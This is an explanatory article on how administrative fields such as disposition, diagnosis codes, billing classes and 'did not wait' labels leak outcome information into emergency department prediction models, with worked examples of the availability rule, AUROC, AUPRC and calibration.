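# Administrative codes and disposition fields as leakage in clinical prediction, and how attribution analysis exposes them

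## What emergency department models predict, and what counts as leakage

An emergency department (ED) prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of a later event, most often that the patient will need a hospital bed. Developers train these models on past visits with known outcomes. Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not be available at the time of prediction. A model with leakage can score very well on old records and then do badly with current patients, because the entries it relied on do not exist yet.

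Many of the entries that cause leakage are administrative. Staff make them to run, count or bill the visit, and they don't measure anything about the patient. The most direct example is the disposition field, which records how the visit ended (admission, discharge home, transfer, death, or departure before any clinician saw the patient). Whether such a field causes leakage depends on when staff fill it in.

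### One visit from arrival to coding

Australian emergency departments record five timestamps for each visit. *Length of stay*, a page from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), lists them as presentation, triage, start of clinical care, end of the episode and physical departure. A timeline from the Queensland Audit Office (2021) shows which staff make the entries.

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman arrives by ambulance at 10:00, short of breath. A triage nurse or an administration officer registers her. By 10:10 the nurse has assessed her and given her a triage category, which sets how soon care should begin. A doctor sees her at 10:50 and orders blood tests, and the first results come back at 11:40. At 12:30 the doctor asks a specialist team for an opinion, and at 13:30 they decide to admit her. In Queensland, clinical staff enter a "depart ready" time once care in the ED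 is complete, and an administration officer makes another entry when the patient physically leaves. This woman leaves at 17:00 because no ward bed is free earlier.

The diagnosis also comes late. AIHW's *Care provided in emergency departments* defines the principal diagnosis as the one established at the end of the emergency episode. She goes home after nine days on the ward, and coders finalise the codes for that stay only after she leaves. These are her ICD codes (diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases) and her diagnosis-related group (DRG), the billing class for the stay.

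A hospital could want a prediction at almost any point during a visit. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, built 12 separate models for a London teaching hospital, the first using only what staff know on arrival and the last using 720 minutes of data. Most developers pick one moment, often the end of triage.

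### The usual targets

Admission is the target that matters most to bed managers. AIHW counted 9.1 million ED presentations in Australia in 2024–25, and 30% of them ended in admission to the same hospital. The share ranged from 24% in Western Australia to 43% in the Australian Capital Territory, partly because hospitals differ in what they admit patients for. They also differ in what they count as an admission. According to AIHW's *Emergency department care 2023–24*, Tasmania has since 2019–20 counted a patient as admitted only if the patient physically leaves the ED for a recognised inpatient area. A model that predicts admission is therefore partly predicting how local hospitals admit patients and record admissions.

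Length of stay is the time from presentation to physical departure. For the woman above, it was seven hours, half of them spent waiting for a ward bed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that length of stay was the most frequent target, often as a yes-or-no question such as whether the stay will exceed four hours.

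Some patients give up waiting and leave. This is recorded as "did not wait" in Australia and "left without being seen" in North America. It accounted for 8.5% of the 629,247 visits in the initial dataset of *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* (Dave, Robert and colleagues, 2026), a study of two Montreal hospitals. Death in the emergency department is far rarer, at 0.19% of the same visits, so researchers who want to predict it usually use a broader outcome. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) uses the first hour of data to predict death at any time during the hospital stay.

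Other models forecast patient counts rather than outcomes for individual patients. Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, forecast hourly arrivals at an ED in Madinah from calendar data and earlier arrival counts. Timing matters here too, and they checked that every feature built from past counts used only data from before the hour being forecast.

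### Prediction time and the availability rule

The formal definition of leakage comes from Shachar Kaufman and colleagues, who presented it at a data-mining conference in 2011 and published a journal version, *Leakage in data mining*, in 2012. They define it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on the model's purpose. In a hospital, it depends mostly on whether the information is available by the time the prediction is made.

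Call that time the prediction time, *t*<sub>pred</sub>: the moment in the visit at which the model must give its answer. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, a set of automated checks on clinical models, give each feature *j* an availability label:

*A<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if *t<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *t*<sub>pred</sub>, and 0 otherwise.

Here *t<sub>j</sub>* is best read as the time at which the hospital stored the value, which can be well after the event it describes. For example, if a blood sample is drawn at 10:55 and the laboratory reports the result at 11:40, a model can't use the result until 11:40. Feature *j* may therefore enter the model only if *A<sub>j</sub>* = 1. For the woman above, this rule gives the following.

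| Entry | Time stored | Usable at the end of triage (10:10)? | Usable three hours after arrival (13:00)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, arrival by ambulance | 10:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Triage category, first vital signs | 10:10 | Yes | Yes |
| First blood results | 11:40 | No | Yes |
| Request for a specialist opinion | 12:30 | No | Yes |
| Disposition ("admitted") | 13:30 | No | No |
| ED length of stay (7 hours) | 17:00 | No | No |
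| ICD codes and DRG of the ward stay | After discharge from the ward | No | No |

Whether a field leaks therefore depends on the prediction time. A feature computed from other features takes the lowest label among its sources. If a "risk score" uses ten triage measurements and the length of stay, its label is 0, because length of stay has label 0. Bao and colleagues also reject any engineered feature with undeclared sources, which seems the only safe default.

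The prediction time also determines which visits belong in the data. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) sets it at three hours after arrival and keeps only visits whose disposition was still open by then, which reduces the data from 118,385 visits to 78,475. Without that step, the model's measured performance would include "predictions" of decisions that doctors had already made.

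The rule against using information recorded after the prediction time is easy to apply to features and forget when selecting patients. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose the completion of triage as their prediction time in advance and barred every later entry as a predictor. They also removed patients who had already suffered the outcome. But they studied only adults who went on to observation or hospital care, and they identified those patients from the recorded disposition and later care location, which a triage nurse does not yet know.

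Researchers disagree somewhat about how broadly to define leakage. Everyone counts information from after the moment of use, but *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) also counts some earlier signs. In sepsis, for example, fever and a fast pulse may be on record before anyone formally labels the condition but when it is already obvious to the clinicians, so a prediction made then helps less. The specialist request at 12:30 is somewhat similar, since a doctor who calls the ward team probably expects an admission. King and colleagues found the number of such requests important in all 12 of their models. The request passes the availability rule, and a bed planner elsewhere in the building can still use the forecast. It seems clearer to reserve "leakage" for breaches of the rule and to judge the usefulness of late predictions separately.

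### Why the breach goes unnoticed

Researchers usually work from an extract with one row per visit and every column filled in, so the age a clerk typed at 10:00 sits beside the disposition a doctor chose at 13:30. Often the extract does not show when each value was recorded. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* notes that MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two widely used public databases of hospital records, have no log of changes to their ICD codes, though both carry explicit warnings against using an admission's codes to predict outcomes of the same admission.

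A model for live use needs training examples that look like unfinished visits, which developers have to build from records of finished ones. King and colleagues used timestamps to do this. They trained their 60-minute model only on visits that lasted more than 60 minutes, and only on data stamped within 60 minutes of arrival. If a developer skips this step, the program still runs without an error, and the model's score goes up.

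Even careful groups can miss leakage. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin and colleagues (2026) predict death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. When they audited their earlier version, they found that it included the total length of the intensive care stay, which is unknown until discharge and longer on average for patients who die. They removed this variable and replaced all their earlier results.

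Testing on randomly held-out data, the standard safeguard in machine learning, does not detect leakage from the disposition field. Suppose a developer accidentally includes that field in a model of admission, shuffles 100,000 finished visits, trains on 70,000 and tests on the other 30,000. The test visits also have their dispositions filled in, so the model can infer the outcome from the field and scores almost perfectly. Random splitting guards against a model that has memorised quirks of its training set, but the disposition field reveals the outcome in both sets. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones fails for the same reason, since staff filled in the disposition in every year.

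Checking the columns against a stated prediction time would expose the problem, as would examining which inputs drive the predictions, commonly with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features. Studies often don't state a prediction time. Six of the 32 studies in the review by Wang and colleagues reported no prediction horizon, and two of those six list disposition among their predictors of length of stay. Including disposition may be defensible in a study that only sets out to explain long stays, but it is hard to see when anyone could use such a model to forecast them, because much of the stay is over by the time the disposition is known.

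### Leaking rows and shortcut features

Leakage can come through rows as well as columns, when related records end up in both the training and the test set. Lasko and colleagues recall the best-known case, CheXNet, a model for reading chest X-rays. Its developers first split their data by image, so images of one patient could appear in both sets, and the model could score better by recognising the patient.

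Hospital visits carry the same risk. Dave and colleagues had 526,145 visits from 268,496 patients and randomly assigned visits, not patients, to the training and test sets, so the same patient could appear in both. The effect is probably small. When they trained on 2015 to 2020 and tested on 2022, the AUROC (a measure of ranking explained below) fell only from 0.861 to 0.853, which they attributed to the pandemic. Some patients still appear in both periods, but that is reasonable for a model meant for the same two hospitals, which will keep seeing returning patients. Keeping one visit per patient, as Wu and colleagues did, or splitting by patient avoids the overlap, but neither fixes a leaking column.

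A shortcut feature is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. Leaking fields are shortcuts, since their values will be absent in use, but many other shortcuts satisfy the availability rule. Lasko and colleagues mention models that learn from which machine took an X-ray, or from the fact that a laboratory ran a test at the weekend. In the London models, a patient's location within the department was a strong predictor, and it is a legitimate input there because the hospital's system supplies it in real time. King and colleagues warn, however, that departments differ in their layout and pathways, so the same feature could mislead at another hospital.

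Lasko and colleagues object to saying that a model "cheats" when it uses such patterns, because the algorithm cannot distinguish disease from hospital routine, and a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why. This is a reasonable defence of many shortcuts, but not of leaking fields, because clinicians could not consult those at the time of prediction either.

### AUROC, AUPRC and calibration

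*From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language technology in the ED, lists AUROC, AUPRC and calibration as the common measures for models that predict disposition. All three compare predictions with outcomes in the test records, so a model that breaks the availability rule can still score well on them.

AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients whom the hospital later admits, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who go home. There are six pairs of one admitted and one discharged patient, and the model ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A systematic review summarised in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found that admission models restricted to triage data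 reach 0.81 to 0.93, so a reported AUROC of 0.99 for such a model is worth checking for leakage.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common the outcome is. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are positive. A common way to compute AUPRC is to rank patients from highest score to lowest and average the precision at each positive case. In the example, the admitted patients rank first and third, so the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83, the same as the AUROC. If there were ten identical copies of each patient who went home, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, because the model would still rank 50 of 60 pairs correctly. But the second admitted patient would drop to twelfth place, where the precision is 2/12, and the AUPRC would fall to 0.58.

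For this reason, Bao and colleagues compare AUPRC only within each dataset, since death rates range from 0.52% to about 8% across datasets. The same effect appears within a single study. In the 2022 test year, Dave and colleagues' AUROC fell, but their AUPRC rose slightly, from 0.586 to 0.591. Their reported sensitivity, specificity and precision imply that about 18.5% of the 2022 visits ended in admission, compared with 17.4% overall, and a higher admission rate alone tends to raise AUPRC.

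Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of admission, about 30 of them should go to a ward. If only 15 do, the model is badly calibrated, however well it ranks them. Halving every probability would not change the AUROC. Calibration matters to bed planners because they add up the probabilities, so ten patients at 30% each mean three beds. The Montreal model tended to overestimate the chance of admission among its higher-risk patients, so a planner who summed those patients' probabilities would hold too many beds. A likely cause is that Dave and colleagues gave admitted patients extra weight in training to make up for their small number. Bao and colleagues warn that this practice distorts probabilities when the outcome is rare.

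## How administrative fields come to contain the outcome

The availability rule requires a storage time for every field, but hospital extracts often lack one. A developer can then consult the data dictionary, the official document that defines each field and explains how to fill it in. The WA Department of Health's *Emergency Department Data Collection Data Dictionary* (2026) defines every field that public emergency departments in Western Australia submit. It accompanies the department's *Emergency Department Patient Activity Data Business Rules* (2026), which govern when staff may enter or change a value. Both documents are meant to help the state count and fund emergency visits. They describe in detail what a field must contain in the end, but only sometimes cover its contents ten minutes after the patient arrives.

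### The fields of an emergency record

The table below shows roughly how the main fields work in Western Australia. A field stored after the prediction time breaks the availability rule whatever the target, but it inflates a model's score most when it reveals the target. The last column therefore lists the outcomes that each completed field can reveal.

| Field | Who writes it | When | Later changes | Outcomes it can reveal |
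|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage category | Triage nurse or doctor | At triage | Only in exceptional cases, such as a second triage after the patient gets worse | Deterioration; death on arrival and direct admission (special codes) |
| Stream | ED staff (optional) | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly discharge home ("Fast Track") |
| Treating clinician and time seen | Clinician who starts care | Start of care | No special rule | Leaving before care (blank) |
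| Bed request | ED clinician | When the patient needs a ward bed | No special rule | Admission, transfer |
| Ward | ED staff | After the decision to admit | No special rule | Admission |
| Departure time | ED staff | When the patient leaves | Staff correct it if an admission falls through | Length of stay |
| Disposition ("departure status") | ED staff | End of the ED visit | Staff correct it if an admission falls through | Admission, transfer, death, leaving before care |
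| ED diagnosis | Clinician, from a short list | End of the ED visit | Corrections for data quality | Leaving before care (blank); how serious the illness proved |
| Emergency billing class | Software | After the visit | Changes when its inputs change | Disposition |
| ICD codes and DRG of the ward stay | Hospital coders | After discharge from the ward | Possible edits during disputes with payers | Admission, complications, death |

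The triage category starts as a clinical judgement, on a scale from 1 (immediate care) to 5 (care within two hours). Western Australia adds three codes that do not measure urgency: 6 for dead on arrival, 7 for a direct admission and 8 for a current inpatient. The data dictionary also prescribes a disposition for each of these three codes, so for these visits the triage category determines the disposition. For example, a patient with code 7 must have the departure status "admitted to the hospital ward".

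The stream field takes only three values, COVID-19, Fast Track and FDV (family and domestic violence), and the dictionary doesn't give the time of entry. A related field shows why the time of entry matters. Rural hospitals record whether violence was the reason for the visit, and when they first tried this indicator, it appeared on both the triage and discharge screens. In one of the dictionary's examples, the patient discloses the violence only during treatment by a doctor. Staff could therefore have entered a "yes" at triage or hours later.

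The entry for the treating clinician can be misleading. A nurse who starts a standard treatment pathway enters a placeholder name in one of the doctor fields, so the "doctor seen" time may refer to a nurse. One permitted type of treating doctor is "Admitting Doctor ED Observation", and another field holds the type of practitioner who authorised the admission. A developer who adds clinician type to a model as a measure of staffing could easily include the admission decision too.

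Hospitals use the ward field, which records the patient's destination, in different ways. In the system that most city hospitals use, it holds the ward of an admitted patient. In the rural system, staff complete it only when they transfer someone to another hospital. The same column therefore reveals admissions in Perth and transfers at rural hospitals.

AIHW's *Non-admitted patient emergency department service episode—episode end status, code N* (2021) is the national standard for recording disposition. Staff may use its admission code only if the patient physically leaves the department for a ward, a short stay unit or hospital care at home. Doctors decide to admit the 78-year-old woman at 13:30, but this code becomes correct only when she leaves at 17:00. If she died in the department at 15:00, her final status would be a death, although her bed request would stay on file.

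The departure time also depends on the disposition. AIHW instructs hospitals to use the end status to guide which moment they record. For an admitted patient, it is when the patient leaves for the ward. In Western Australia, it is when death is certified for a patient who dies, and it can be when staff first notice the absence of a patient who gives up waiting.

Billing classes are assigned last. Software assigns each emergency visit to a class of the Australian Emergency Care Classification using the patient's diagnosis, age group, visit type, triage category, mode of transport and disposition, so the class is never available before the disposition. A DRG classifies the ward stay and is assigned even later, which also delays any daily count of patients by DRG. By definition, an emergency visit with a DRG led to a ward stay.

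### Routes from the outcome to the field

Some fields restate the label. The Western Australian record has both a "departure status" and a "destination on departure", and the codes of the second include "admitted", "did not wait" and "mortuary". A developer who deletes only the first therefore leaves the outcome in the data. If the target is length of stay, subtracting the arrival time from the departure time gives the answer. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, describes the same fault in public questionnaire datasets, where a fixed rule turns the answers into the label. A model trained on those answers reconstructs the rule, so its high score is not evidence that it can detect autism by other means.

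Other fields record a decision that someone has already made. The bed request is the clearest example. When no one has recorded when the decision to admit a same-day patient was made, auditors in Western Australia may use the time of the bed request instead, so the state treats the two as nearly equivalent. Treatment can work the same way, though less reliably. Lasko and colleagues mention antibiotics started for sepsis, which can reveal the diagnosis, and weaning from a ventilator, which typically happens close to discharge. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used the number of medicines dispensed to predict admission. They counted only doses dispensed before the prediction, so the feature obeys the availability rule, but they still worried that it might reflect the doctor's emerging plan for the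 patient and reran their two-hour model without it.

Coding after discharge is a third source. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest several days later and dies. Early in the stay, the record lists only abdominal pain, but the final codes cover the whole sequence, so a model that uses them can "predict" the death from the cardiac arrest code. In MIMIC-IV, trained staff assign the codes after reviewing signed notes, so every code is assigned with hindsight, even those for conditions that doctors recognised on the first day.

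Later corrections are harder to spot because the new value sits in an old row under the original arrival time. Suppose staff move a man to the short stay unit at 14:00 and record him as admitted, but then cancel the admission and he goes home at 18:00. The WA Department of Health requires staff to change his status from "admitted" to what happened and to move the end of the visit to 18:00. A model running live at 15:00 would have received a status of "admitted", but the extract shows a discharge. The correction makes the record more accurate, which is what the state needs, but less like the record that existed during the visit.

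Even basic details can change in this way. When an unconscious woman arrives without identification, staff register her as "Unknown Female", give her a new record number and enter her date of birth as 1 July of an estimated year. Once they know who she is, they merge the new number with her existing one. The extract then contains her true age and her earlier visits, which a model would not have had at triage, when a prediction might have mattered most. A feature such as "admissions in the past year" is therefore safe for most patients but leaks later information for her.

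These changes are hard to find in the extract. Hospitals can correct records from July to September until 30 November, so an entry for 1 July can change almost five months after the patient has left. The state's collection stamps each record with the time it was loaded, but every update overwrites that time. Only one hospital's system sends the time of its own last update.

Blank and default values are the remaining route, and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Every patient in the waiting room has a blank admission number. In the finished data, the number is missing only for patients the hospital did not admit, so a blank shows that the patient was not admitted. Similarly, the time a doctor first saw the patient stays blank if the patient leaves before care begins. Some patients leave before a clerk registers them, so they also have no hospital record number.

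Quality checks make missing diagnoses a more reliable indicator of disposition. The state's rules forbid a diagnosis for a patient labeled "did not wait", and the billing software returns an error if it finds one or if an admitted patient has no valid diagnosis. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to make blanks agree with outcomes, and cleaner data makes it easier for a model to infer the disposition from those blanks. Replacing the blanks with an average or a zero doesn't solve this, since a model can learn that value too.

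A missing value can be informative without being a leak. Clinicians order tests when they suspect something, so patients with a result differ from those without one. Lasko and colleagues call this "informative missingness". If no one has ordered a blood test by 13:00, the missing result reflects a judgement, and that information would also be available to a live model at 13:00. Using the same information in a model that predicts at 10:10 is a leak, because almost nobody has a result by then.

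Identifiers can also predict the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe datasets in which researchers collect mostly positive and mostly negative cases from separate sources and then number the patients in order, so that a low number predicts a positive case. Hospital systems produce identifiers with the same problem, such as the admission number above, and there is rarely a good reason to give a model any of them.

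### One field, several targets

The triage category is a legitimate predictor of admission for a model that runs at the end of triage. A nurse has just assigned it from what was visible at the time, and it will be available for nearly every patient in live use. Şakiroğlu and Çolak studied 387,407 visits to a Boston hospital, which uses a different five-level scale. Admitted patients tended to have more urgent scores than patients who went home, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The rank correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means complete separation. One would expect a moderate association like this from an early judgement made before the outcome was known.

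The same column is a leak if the target is the triage category, as in a tool that suggests a category to the nurse. It is also a leak if a model must predict admission when the patient arrives at 10:00, ten minutes before the nurse assigns the category. If the target is the emergency billing class, the category is part of the formula that determines it. A developer might reasonably use the category to fill in missing billing classes for finished visits, but the result would not be a forecast. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, similarly distinguishes classification from early prediction. Blood tests of kidney function help to define the disease, so they suit a model that classifies patients who already have it. A high score on that task is not evidence of early prediction.

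Even for admission, the category needs some checking. Codes 7 and 8 are known at triage and so pass the availability rule, but they mark patients whose admission was arranged before they arrived or who were already in hospital. These visits should be excluded from the data because there is nothing to predict. Category 5 has a smaller problem. Under the dictionary's rules, staff enter it for a 15-year-old they refer at triage to the children's hospital, however ill the child is, so some of the "non-urgent" patients in the data are really patients who went elsewhere.

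A triage category can leak the outcome if staff update it during the visit. When a patient deteriorates in the waiting room, a nurse in a Western Australian city hospital may triage them again and change the category. A model that uses the new category to predict deterioration would then have the outcome among its inputs. The national standard, AIHW's *Non-admitted patient emergency department service episode—triage category, code N* (2021), avoids this by requiring hospitals to report the original category, even if they also keep the new one. Two extracts covering the same visits could therefore use the same name for this column even though it leaks the outcome in only one of them.

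### Present-on-admission flags

US hospitals flag each ICD diagnosis code to show whether the patient already had the condition on admission. A developer could keep only the codes marked "yes", which seems like an easy fix for the leakage.

However, coders assign the flags after the codes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* quotes an instruction from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, to add the flag "subsequent to the assignment of the ICD-10-CM codes". Coders therefore choose the flag with the whole stay in view. The flag indicates when the disease began, but the availability rule depends on when the hospital stored the information.

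Suppose a scan on the woman's third day on the ward shows a blood clot in her lung, and her doctors conclude that it caused the breathlessness she arrived with. The coder correctly marks the clot as present on admission, but at 10:10 on the first day the triage nurse knew only that she was short of breath. A model trained on that code would learn to rely on a diagnosis that no one had made at triage.

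Filtering by the present-on-admission flag probably reduces leakage, because it removes complications that arose on the ward, such as a cardiac arrest on the fourth day. The leakage that remains is harder to notice, because a code for a clot in the lung looks like an ordinary reason for admission, while a code for cardiac arrest in a mortality model would make most readers suspicious.

For the same reason, the article recommends relying only on storage times. MIMIC doesn't include storage times for its codes, so even a careful developer could not check the flag there.

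### The framework of Davis and colleagues

The usual advice on leakage, the "no time machine rule", amounts to the availability rule. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis and colleagues (2023) argue that clinical models need more nuance. They define label leakage as contamination of a model's inputs with information about the outcome, and they assess features by considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. Their definition covers more than breaches of the availability rule, so it allows for some leakage to be "appropriate", and they give examples. A bed request recorded in good time could count as appropriate leakage.

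In an emergency department, cadence can mean how often the model predicts. Şakiroğlu and Çolak's model runs on arrival and then every 30 minutes for two hours, so a developer has to apply the availability rule separately to each run. If the runs continued into the afternoon, a bed request made at 13:30 would be a valid input only for runs after that time.

Perspective can be read as the standpoint of the prediction, in particular whether the model predicts an event or describes one that has already happened. Software that checks the billing of finished visits describes past events, so it can use the disposition field freely, whereas a forecast for the bed manager cannot.

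Applicability concerns whether a prediction is still useful for a given patient. Şakiroğlu and Çolak tested their model on two groups. The first contained the same 77,481 visits at every step, which made the scores comparable over time, but after two hours it included some patients who had already left. For those patients, they froze the inputs at the last entry before departure to exclude anything recorded afterwards. This satisfied the availability rule, but a prediction was no longer useful for those patients. The second group contained only patients still in the department, which is closer to what a hospital would face.

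The availability rule seems a better first test than the questions Davis and colleagues raise, because a program can apply it. Their questions are most useful for features that pass the rule, where someone still has to judge whether the prediction helps its user.

### The case for using diagnosis codes

Banning every diagnosis code would discard real information. Clinicians often know a diagnosis within minutes, as with a burn or a broken limb, and chronic conditions such as diabetes begin long before the visit. On this view, if the triage nurse can see a burn at 10:10, a model that learns from the burn code uses information the hospital had at 10:10, no matter when a coder entered the code.

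*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* accepts that some diagnoses are known early, which is the strongest argument for using their codes. But that argument supports giving the model the early information, not the code itself. In live use the burn code will be missing at 10:10, so the hospital must supply the information in another form, such as the presenting complaint or the triage note, and the developer should train the model on that form. Early diagnoses are also hard to identify afterwards. A broken wrist may be obvious at the desk, while a broken hip may need a scan, but the codes in the extract don't show when each diagnosis was made.

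A problem list, the running list of a patient's conditions that doctors maintain during care, is a better source than administrative codes if the hospital timestamps it. A developer can then exclude entries added after the prediction time. MIMIC doesn't include a problem list. Administrative codes are also used for billing, so they reflect what clinicians thought and what the hospital could charge for, as well as the patient's condition.

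Codes from earlier visits are the easiest to defend as predictors, because the hospital had most or all of them before the patient arrived. Şakiroğlu and Çolak discarded all diagnosis codes from the current visit and counted only those from emergency visits and hospital stays that had ended before it began. More than half of the visits had no earlier codes, and across the whole dataset the count was almost unrelated to whether the patient was admitted (a rank correlation of 0.04). Among visits with at least one earlier code, discharged patients had slightly more than admitted patients, with a median of two against one, which Şakiroğlu and Çolak attribute to frequent visitors with minor symptoms. A simple count gives heart failure and a sore throat the same weight, so the result is weak evidence against earlier codes in general.

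Their cut-off also leaves a small gap, because it uses the date the earlier stay ended, and coders finish their work after that. A patient who returns two days after leaving a ward may arrive before the codes from that stay are final, and hospitals are often particularly interested in patients who return so soon. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* adds that insurers' reviews can lead to later edits. Neither problem matters much for codes from a year ago.

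In the same study, the number of medicines a patient took at home was a far stronger sign of long-term illness, with a median of nine for admitted patients and three for those who went home. Timing is again a concern, because the list of medicines was recorded during the visit. In their main analysis, Şakiroğlu and Çolak used any list that a nurse had entered before the patient left the department. A count of zero could then mean that the patient took no medicines or went home before anyone asked. Their second analysis counted only entries stored by the time of each prediction, allowing an extra 15 minutes for the prediction made on arrival.

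## The "did not wait" label as predictor, target and exclusion rule

"Did not wait" is one value of the disposition field. Developers may use it as an input to a model that predicts admission, as the outcome to predict, or as a reason to exclude visits before training. Staff always record it too late for a model that runs at triage to use, but the damage depends on how the developer uses it.

### Who gets the label, and when

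The Victorian Department of Health's *VEMD Manual 2025-26, Section 6* (2026) assigns code 11, "left at own risk, without treatment", to patients who leave before a "definitive service provider" sees them. These patients may have told nobody, ignored advice to stay or received no advice about alternatives. Hospitals also call them "did not wait" or "failed to answer". Patients who leave after staff have explained their other options get code 10, and those whom staff send to a nearby general practice or primary care clinic get code 30. Patients who leave against advice after treatment has started get code 5.

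The national standard assigns the "did not wait" label partly based on what patients intend to do next. AIHW has a separate code for people who leave after hearing about another health service, but it applies only if they give a reasonable indication that they will seek help elsewhere. If their intention is unclear, they count as "did not wait". Two people who leave after the same conversation can therefore get different labels.

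Definitions also differ between countries on who must have seen the patient. CMS's *Emergency Care Access & Timeliness (HOQR)*, a quality measure for US hospitals, counts people who leave before seeing a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician's assistant. Western Health's *FirstNet* (2023), a staff guide from a Melbourne hospital group, treats a blood test or scan ordered by a nurse as treatment. If a nurse orders a blood test for a man with chest pain and he goes home before a doctor reaches him, he left without being seen under the US definition, but after treatment started under Western Health's. NHS Wales' *Urgent and Emergency Care Discharge Status* separates patients by whether they left before or after the initial assessment, so he could share a code with someone who left halfway through treatment. Models trained to predict leaving under different definitions therefore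 predict slightly different things.

The Western Health guide also shows that staff record the label after the patient has left. They open the discharge window, select "Left At Own Risk Without Treatment" and type in the time the patient left. The patient then drops off the department's live list, so nobody on that list has the label.

The recorded departure time may be wrong, because staff in Victoria and Western Australia may enter the time they first noticed that the patient had gone. *Using RFID Data to Improve the Identification of Abandonment Behavior* (Ravid, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at a large academic hospital. When a bed becomes free, a nurse calls the next patient and, if nobody answers, records that the patient has left. A patient who left after 20 minutes but was called after 90 can therefore appear to have waited 90 minutes.

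### A small gain in testing and too many expected admissions

Suppose a developer removes "admitted" from the inputs of an admission model but keeps a yes-or-no column for "did not wait". That column still leaks information about the outcome, because the disposition field holds only one code per visit, so a patient with this label was almost never admitted. The developer may miss the leak because the column describes what the patient did.

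Take 1,000 triaged visits. The hospital admits 300 patients, 70 do not wait, and 630 receive treatment and go home. Without the label, the model has an AUROC of 0.80. Assume that it ranks admitted patients above the 70 leavers as reliably as it ranks them above the 630. With the label, it can put all 70 leavers at the bottom and get every comparison with them right, but its ranking of the 630 does not improve:

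AUROC = (630 × 0.80 + 70 × 1.00) / 700 = 0.82

A rise of 0.02 would not look suspicious, and 0.82 is near the bottom of the usual range for triage models. The gain equals the share of non-admitted patients who left, here 10%, multiplied by the gap between the model's starting AUROC and 1, here 0.20. A higher rate of leaving increases the gain only slightly. *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen* reported that patients left in 15,473 of 170,536 visits to The Ottawa Hospital, or 9.1%. With the same 30% admission rate and starting AUROC, the gain there would still be less than 0.03.

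In live use, the label is blank for every patient. The training data contained 930 visits with a blank label, and 300 of them ended in admission. If the other features do not distinguish patients who will leave from the rest, the model's predicted admission probabilities will average 300/930, or 32.3%. A planner who adds up the probabilities for 1,000 new arrivals would then prepare about 323 beds instead of 300, even though the model may rank patients no worse than it did before the developer added the label.

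Other features usually reduce this error, because the people who leave tend to be less ill. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients are urgent, of whom 270 are admitted and 10 leave, and 500 are non-urgent, of whom 30 are admitted and 60 leave. A model that also uses urgency predicts admission for 270/490 of the urgent patients and 30/440 of the non-urgent patients, or about 310 in total. This reduces the excess from 23 to 10.

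A feature that measures crowding can have the opposite effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients leave during a crowded period, and all of them would have gone home anyway. Of the 800 who stay, 300 are admitted, so a model trained on the patients who stay in such periods predicts that 37.5% of arrivals will need a bed. It therefore predicts 375 admissions instead of 300, at a time when beds are hardest to find. A leaving rate this high is realistic. On the busiest days at Children's National Hospital in Washington, nearly one in five children left unseen, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *How a Children's Hospital Reduced LWBS by 70%* (2026).

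### Predicting who will leave

When a model predicts whether a patient will leave before being seen, the "did not wait" label is the target, and the leakage risk lies in the inputs. Total waiting time is a particular risk because the wait ends when a clinician sees the patient or the patient leaves, so the total is not known until the outcome is. The time waited so far is a legitimate input.

Sarty (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Patients Who Leave Without Being Seen*, studied 101,266 records of children who visited an emergency department in Halifax, Nova Scotia, over three years. The best model used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Wilson's *Machine learning to identify attributes that predict patients who leave*, a one-page graphic about the journal version, lists the most influential attributes as triage time, the number of patients in the department,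 length of stay, driving distance and age.

Length of stay is the most worrying attribute, and neither Sarty's abstract nor Wilson's graphic explains how the study measured it. If it covers the whole visit, it is a leak. It could also mean the time a child had waited so far, or a recent average for the department, and either would be a fair input. The data appear to have one row per visit, which weakly suggests a total duration rather than a running one.

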